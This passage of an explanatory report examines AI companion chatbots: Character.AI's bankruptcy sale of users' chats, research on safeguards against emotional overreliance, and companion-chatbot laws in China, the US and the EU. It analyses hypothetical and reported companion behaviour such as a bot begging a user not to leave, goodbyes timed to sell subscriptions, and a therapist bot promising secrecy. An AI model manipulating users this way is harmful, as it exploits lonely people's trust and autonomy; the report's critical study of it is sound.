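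OpenAI also had safety reasons to move people to newer models. Many of the delusional users' chat logs came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI had listed lower emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Keeping GPT-4o for the users most attached to it would probably have left a riskier model with some of the people most vulnerable to it. A company can still try to make the ending less painful, but *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform had deliberately designed how these relationships should end.

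### The sale of Character.AI

When a company fails, somebody else may take over both the companion and the user's secrets. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Earlier in the year it had settled several lawsuits over self-harm and suicide among teenagers. It held an auction on December 1 and named two winners the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026):

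- Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC would get the app, website, brand and AI models for over $32 million in cash and other consideration.
- Disney would pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain claims that the company holds.

Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs, which had been formed a day earlier, to open the bidding at $10 million. The company tried to keep its backer secret, but the judge required it to disclose that the backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. As of December 5, the court had not approved either sale. It has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete both sales around December 31.

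State attorneys general say the company holds private chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The records link each chat to a user's profile and include risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to a press release described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

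Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chats, and that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s will go to Smirks and Pangs. However, the account of a child who gave a false age could still be transferred unless the company identifies the child in some other way.

The company's argument for continuity has some merit, because deleting every chat would protect users' privacy but erase the shared history that some of them value most. Asking each user before the transfer would avoid choosing between privacy and continuity for everyone, but someone who is afraid of losing a companion may feel pressured to agree.

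In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.ai and its users' data, including that the buyer honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). A draft contract that the company filed on November 5 contained none of the nine, though the court could still add protections when it approves a sale (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Later that month, 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale itself.

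The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy. North Carolina's attorney general says the court has ordered the appointment of one (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026).

Much of the dispute concerns what the company had promised. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attorneys general quote the line "we do not sell personal information" from a privacy policy, while the Justice Department's office called the policy "ambiguous". According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), a chatbot posing as a therapist went further when two consumer groups tested it, promising that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". A model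 can produce such a promise simply because therapists say similar things, but a user who believes it may confide more.

### Which uses of the chats would be manipulative?

The Consumer Federation of America has warned that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit these chats (Rijo, *What the therapist bot heard*, 2026). Nobody has shown that Character.AI, its chosen buyer or anyone else has misused them.

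Some uses of people's chats would violate their privacy without manipulating them. If a new owner trained a model on Dana's chats without asking her, it might break a promise or a law, but the training itself wouldn't influence her decisions. If the owner showed her a clearly labelled advert for a bereavement group because she had mentioned a death, she might find this intrusive, but she could still judge the offer for herself.

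Using what Dana confided to get around her judgement would be manipulative. If the new owner's software found that she is loneliest on Sunday nights, it could have Tomas wait until then to say that he is scared of losing her and mention the premium plan. Dana would see a worried friend and miss that the company had timed a sales message for her weakest moment. Outsiders would struggle to detect this without seeing the company's targeting rules or comparing messages across many users. A fraudster who bought the chats and used her secrets to pose as an old friend would also be manipulating her.

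The owner could also exploit Dana without manipulating her, by charging her more because her chats suggest she would never leave. That seems unfair, but it doesn't depend on any mistake in her reasoning.

### Companies withdraw products all the time

One view is that losing a companion is an ordinary consumer disappointment. Carmakers discontinue models and broadcasters cancel series, and customers usually cope. A company can't be expected to run every old chatbot forever.

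De Freitas and colleagues tested this by asking 120 Replika users to imagine that Replika, a pet and several favourite products had each ceased to exist. They expected to be as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing Replika (both 75 out of 100). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than the app or any other product, including their favourite brand (47), though less than the pet (75).

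This suggests that losing a companion is more than a disappointment for some users. But Replika's chief executive helped recruit the participants through the company's official communities, so they were probably unusually attached. People can also misjudge how they will feel. In a separate survey of 101 Replika users from Reddit, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close human friend, but less close than to a family member.

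People also grieve for fictional characters, so grief alone doesn't set companions apart. A more important difference is that an update can change a companion for all its users at once, whereas the owner of a discontinued car can keep driving it and fans of a cancelled series can keep their copies. Updates can change online games in the same way, but a companion's provider may also hold years of a user's confessions, which a game's publisher usually doesn't.

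Unlike a car, a companion can also plead with its user on behalf of the company that controls it. For example, the company could have it say a tearful goodbye the night before a subscription expires to get the user to renew. Withdrawing a companion is not manipulative in itself. Nothing in these studies suggests that Replika or OpenAI made their changes to extract money from grieving users, and both changes angered paying customers.

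## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

Safeguards can interrupt several of the steps between an absorbing conversation and harm. A company can remind users that they are talking to a machine, suggest breaks, let them leave without the chatbot arguing, make the chatbot less affectionate, or let them delete what it remembers. It can also look for signs that someone relies on the chatbot too much, and keep children out of some kinds of conversation. Governments have begun to require several of these measures, but researchers have tested few of them on people who use companions.

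### Reminders and breaks

Lawmakers who require reminders assume that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that research doesn't support this. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper from February 2026. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is a machine and won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen their attachment.

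Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could hurt isolated people by repeatedly telling them that their main source of support isn't a person. They infer this from related research rather than from a test of reminders, so the harm, like the benefit, is unproven. They would keep reminders, but want researchers to find out when a reminder protects someone and when it should be delayed.

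In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, labelling advice as AI-written did not make it significantly less influential, which is another reason for doubt. Users may also stop reading a notice that appears every day. A reminder might be more useful to someone who believes a chatbot is sentient, though that is only a guess.

Break reminders usually depend on a timer, which may be the wrong trigger. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who considered themselves dependent used chatbots more often than the others, and their use had grown more, but session length did not distinguish the two groups. Someone who opens an app 30 times a day for five minutes spends two and a half hours on it without triggering a reminder set for two-hour sessions.

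The survey covered general-purpose chatbots, and people who talk to AI companions may have longer sessions. It also relied on people's own judgement of whether they were dependent. Existing questionnaires did not classify those who considered themselves dependent as dependent, so either these people were wrong about themselves or the questionnaires failed to detect their dependence.

The evidence that interruptions work is better for other media. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, review studies in which obstacles such as time limits and delays reduced mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. They also built six deliberately inconvenient chatbots and had 24 people use them for short writing tasks. One made users write a draft before it replied, and another hid its reply after 15 seconds. All six made the work harder and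 slower than an ordinary chatbot, and left people feeling that the result was more their own.

A companion could do the same by asking Dana what she thinks of her sister's behaviour before giving its own opinion. But Chen and Gero measured ownership of a piece of writing, not attachment, and someone who wants comfort may resent an obstacle that a writer would tolerate.

### Exits, warmth and memory

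One safeguard is to avoid manipulative goodbyes, as the well-being app Flourish already does. In the experiment by De Freitas and two colleagues, people left sooner after a kind farewell than after a manipulative one. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether easier exits reduce dependence.

Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companions never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves, and never imply that the user is responsible for their needs. The advice is sensible and based on teenagers' posts, but the researchers did not build and test such a companion.

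The evidence is strongest for making chatbots less relationship-seeking, because the month-long randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues found that people were less attached to colder models. But people felt comfortable confiding in every version. Their comfort with self-disclosure averaged 68 out of 100, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. People might therefore tell a colder chatbot nearly as many secrets as a warm one.

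JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, recommends a default chatbot with little sycophancy, no simulated empathy and no romantic conversation. Users could choose a more intimate version after creating an account. The trial didn't test this arrangement, since it assigned people a chatbot personality at random. Given the choice, those most likely to become attached might be the first to switch to the more intimate version.

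Namvarpour and colleagues also want users to be able to delete memories or start the relationship over. This may do little to reduce attachment, since giving the chatbot a memory made little difference in the four-week trial. It could do more to prevent manipulation, because a company can't exploit Dana's fear of growing old alone if it has no record of that fear. The company would have to delete its own copies of the conversation as well as the notes that the chatbot uses. The trial didn't let anyone delete memories, so it provides no evidence about the effects of doing so.

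### Can software detect overreliance?

A company could also intervene only when a user seems to be in trouble, so that other users aren't interrupted. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, tested whether AI models can find the warning signs. They used earlier research to compile a list of 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings are justified. A second list contains 35 harms to the user, to particular relationships or to the user's wider social life. The lists are separate because people can rely heavily on a companion without coming to harm.

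They applied both lists to conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, which left 114 from 110 people. Three to five researchers labelled each transcript, and a label counted only if most of them agreed.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the transcripts, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of those messages. Harm linked to the chatbot appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

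The 63% doesn't mean that most of these users relied on chatbots too much, because the most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. One example is a user who asked a character about its "life as a spy". Harm is also defined broadly. The examples of negative emotions linked to the relationship include a woman who despaired because she couldn't afford a therapist, after her chatbot had reasonably suggested seeing one.

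Nguyen and colleagues then had three openly available AI models look for each behaviour in turn. The table shows results for the best version of some detectors. Precision is the share of flagged messages that showed the behaviour, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector found.

| Behaviour | Transcripts containing it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 58 | 63% | 79% |
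| Shares private life | 35 | 79% | 91% |
| Depends on the chatbot emotionally | 16 | 79% | 78% |
| Lets the chatbot judge emotional matters | 13 | 100% | 87% |
| Feels no need to talk to other people | 5 | None found | 0% |
| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | None found | 0% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors met the researchers' standard in at least one version. The other two, which were meant to detect perhaps the most worrying behaviours, missed every case, although the transcripts contained only six in total.

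The detectors would probably do worse in everyday use than these figures suggest. The researchers tried many versions of each detector and reported the one that scored best on the same data. The detectors could also read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a system that had to react immediately couldn't do.

The biggest problem is that the test contained one real case for every four other messages, whereas real cases are much rarer in practice. Emotional dependence appeared in 178 of 12,726 user messages, or 1.4%. The detector's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the other messages in the test. In 10,000 ordinary messages, we would then expect:

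- about 140 real cases, of which the detector would find 108
- about 500 false alarms among the other 9,860 messages
- a precision of 108 / (108 + 500), or about 18%

This estimate may be too harsh, because the researchers made half of the other messages difficult by choosing ones that showed a different behaviour from the list. If all the false alarms came from those messages, the precision in ordinary use would be about 56%, so nearly half of the flags would still be wrong.

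A false alarm could lead an app to interrupt a relationship that is helping someone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest looking for repeated patterns instead of single messages, and responding mildly, for example by asking a user who keeps deferring to the chatbot what she thinks. They say that automated detection alone shouldn't justify anything drastic. They also warn that looking for these patterns means monitoring very intimate conversations, and that a company could use the results to increase engagement. A list of users who can't bear to be apart from their companions could also help a company sell them things.

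The study tested detection but did not test whether any response helps. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is using court documents and simulated conversations to find the right moment to intervene. The team might warn users or change the chatbot's replies, but so far it has only described plans.

### What the laws require

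China has the most detailed rules. Its interim measures on human-like AI took effect on July 15, 2026 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. A work assistant or customer service bot is exempt if it doesn't do this. In its summary of the rules, the law firm Latham & Watkins considers them unlikely to apply to providers outside China (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

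The 32 articles address nearly every safeguard discussed so far. According to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a provider must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI, and remind them with a pop-up or similar notice if they show signs of excessive dependence
- remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use
- offer an easy way to leave, and announce in advance if it is going to shut the service down
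- let users copy and delete their chat histories, and get their consent before giving the data to anyone else, unless a law provides otherwise
- step in when a user is clearly at risk of suicide, and contact a guardian or emergency contact

The two-hour reminder applies to all users, according to the full translation, although Latham & Watkins present it as a duty only towards those who show signs of dependence.

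A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum doubles if someone's life or health is harmed. Such a fine would matter little to a large company, so the power to order it to stop the service is probably the stronger deterrent.

American rules are narrower. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, according to JCOTS. For minors, it also requires notices that the chatbot isn't human and break reminders every three hours, and it prohibits sexually explicit material. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after the industry obtained changes, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. New York had already passed a law requiring "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to suicidal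 thoughts.

Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026. Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Washington and others modelled their proposals on SB 243. Most state proposals combine notices that the chatbot isn't human with crisis procedures, annual reports and stricter protection for minors. JCOTS warns that the exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots, that terms like "reasonable efforts" are vague and that state attorneys general often lack the resources to enforce the rules.

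Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August. The KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors break reminders after three hours, had passed the House. The GUARD Act, which would ban minors from using AI companions, had only been introduced. JCOTS recommends that Virginia act, but acknowledges that the available policies are untested.

### "Please don't leave, I need you"

Suppose Dana types "Goodnight, I'm logging off" and her AI companion, Tomas, replies, "Please don't leave, I need you." Whether that reply is legal depends on where Dana lives and, in China, on her exact wording.

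Under Article 19 of the Chinese measures, users can ask to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. The provider must then stop the service promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. If "logging off" counts as a keyword, the reply almost certainly breaks this rule. If Dana had typed "I should sleep soon", the case for a violation would be weaker, because people often say this and then keep chatting.

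If Tomas wrote the same words in the middle of a conversation, Article 19 wouldn't apply, and a regulator would have to rely on broader bans. One ban covers pandering to users, making them emotionally dependent and damaging their real relationships. In the Japanese translation and the law firm's summary, a violation seems to require all three. Economic Information Daily's English version joins them with "or", so causing dependence would be enough. If all three are required, Tomas's plea would be legal unless it also harmed Dana's relationship with someone like her sister.

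Another ban covers psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Staying for five more minutes probably isn't such a decision, but buying a lifetime subscription to console Tomas might be. Providers also may not make addiction or psychological control a goal of their service. A single message can't prove such a goal, though internal documents might.

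California's SB 243 would probably allow the message. None of the requirements JCOTS describes concerns goodbyes, and the mandatory notices and breaks apply to minors. If Dana were 15, the app would have to remind her that Tomas isn't human, but he could still beg her to stay. Some newer state laws might forbid such pleas, since many proposals limit manipulative design features for minors. JCOTS also recommends a ban, covering users of any age, on designs that make it harder to leave than to stay. That would apply to Tomas's reply much more clearly.

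The EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulative techniques, so a regulator would need to show both that a chatbot's message was manipulative and that it was connected to harm. One bedtime plea to keep chatting would be a weak case, but thousands sent to users who were losing sleep would be a stronger one, especially if the company knew about them.

### Limits for minors

China bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like AI services. Providers must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which parents can receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending. A 15-year-old could therefore probably still talk to a fictional character, as long as it didn't play the role of a partner or relative.

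A White House executive order discouraged US states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, which JCOTS says led several states to concentrate on minors. Yet adults have suffered the same kinds of harm. None of the limits for minors would have protected Allan Brooks from his mathematical delusion, for example.

Character.AI went further than SB 243 by announcing that it would end open-ended role-play for under-18s. This should remove the most immersive part of the product for teenagers the company correctly identifies as minors. The announcement is not evidence that teenagers are better off, because some may have given a false age or moved to another app, and others may have lost something that helped them. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow the same teenagers before and after the change and record which other chatbots they used.

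JCOTS notes that rules requiring age checks may lead companies to collect more data about children. This is a serious drawback, because a company that goes bankrupt may try to sell that data.

### Objections to regulation

Adults are free to choose partners and hobbies that other people consider bad for them, and it isn't obvious why AI companions should be different. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that any list of worrying behaviours contains assumptions about how people should seek comfort. Adults' freedom to choose is a good argument against banning companions for them, but a weaker one against banning pleas like Tomas's. Dana could still talk to him every night if he didn't plead with her when she wanted to go to bed. If she enjoys a clingy character, she could choose one through an opt-in setting like the one JCOTS proposes for intimate features.

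Companions relieve loneliness for a short time, and a rule that makes them colder or interrupts conversations could take that relief away from people who have nobody else to call. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people given colder chatbots ended up about as healthy as people given warm ones, which suggests that the average loss would be small. But most participants weren't isolated people with an established companion, and Replika users' reaction to the 2023 update shows how badly a sudden change can go. New rules would be safer if companies applied them gradually or to new users first.

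The First Amendment may limit what US lawmakers can do. Courts may decide that a chatbot's output is protected speech, or that users have a right to receive it, since the amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. JCOTS thinks it is too early to say whether anyone will challenge the state laws on these grounds. It recommends regulating design features instead of content, which works well for a hidden cancel button but less well for a chatbot message such as "Please don't leave, I need you", because the words themselves are the design feature.
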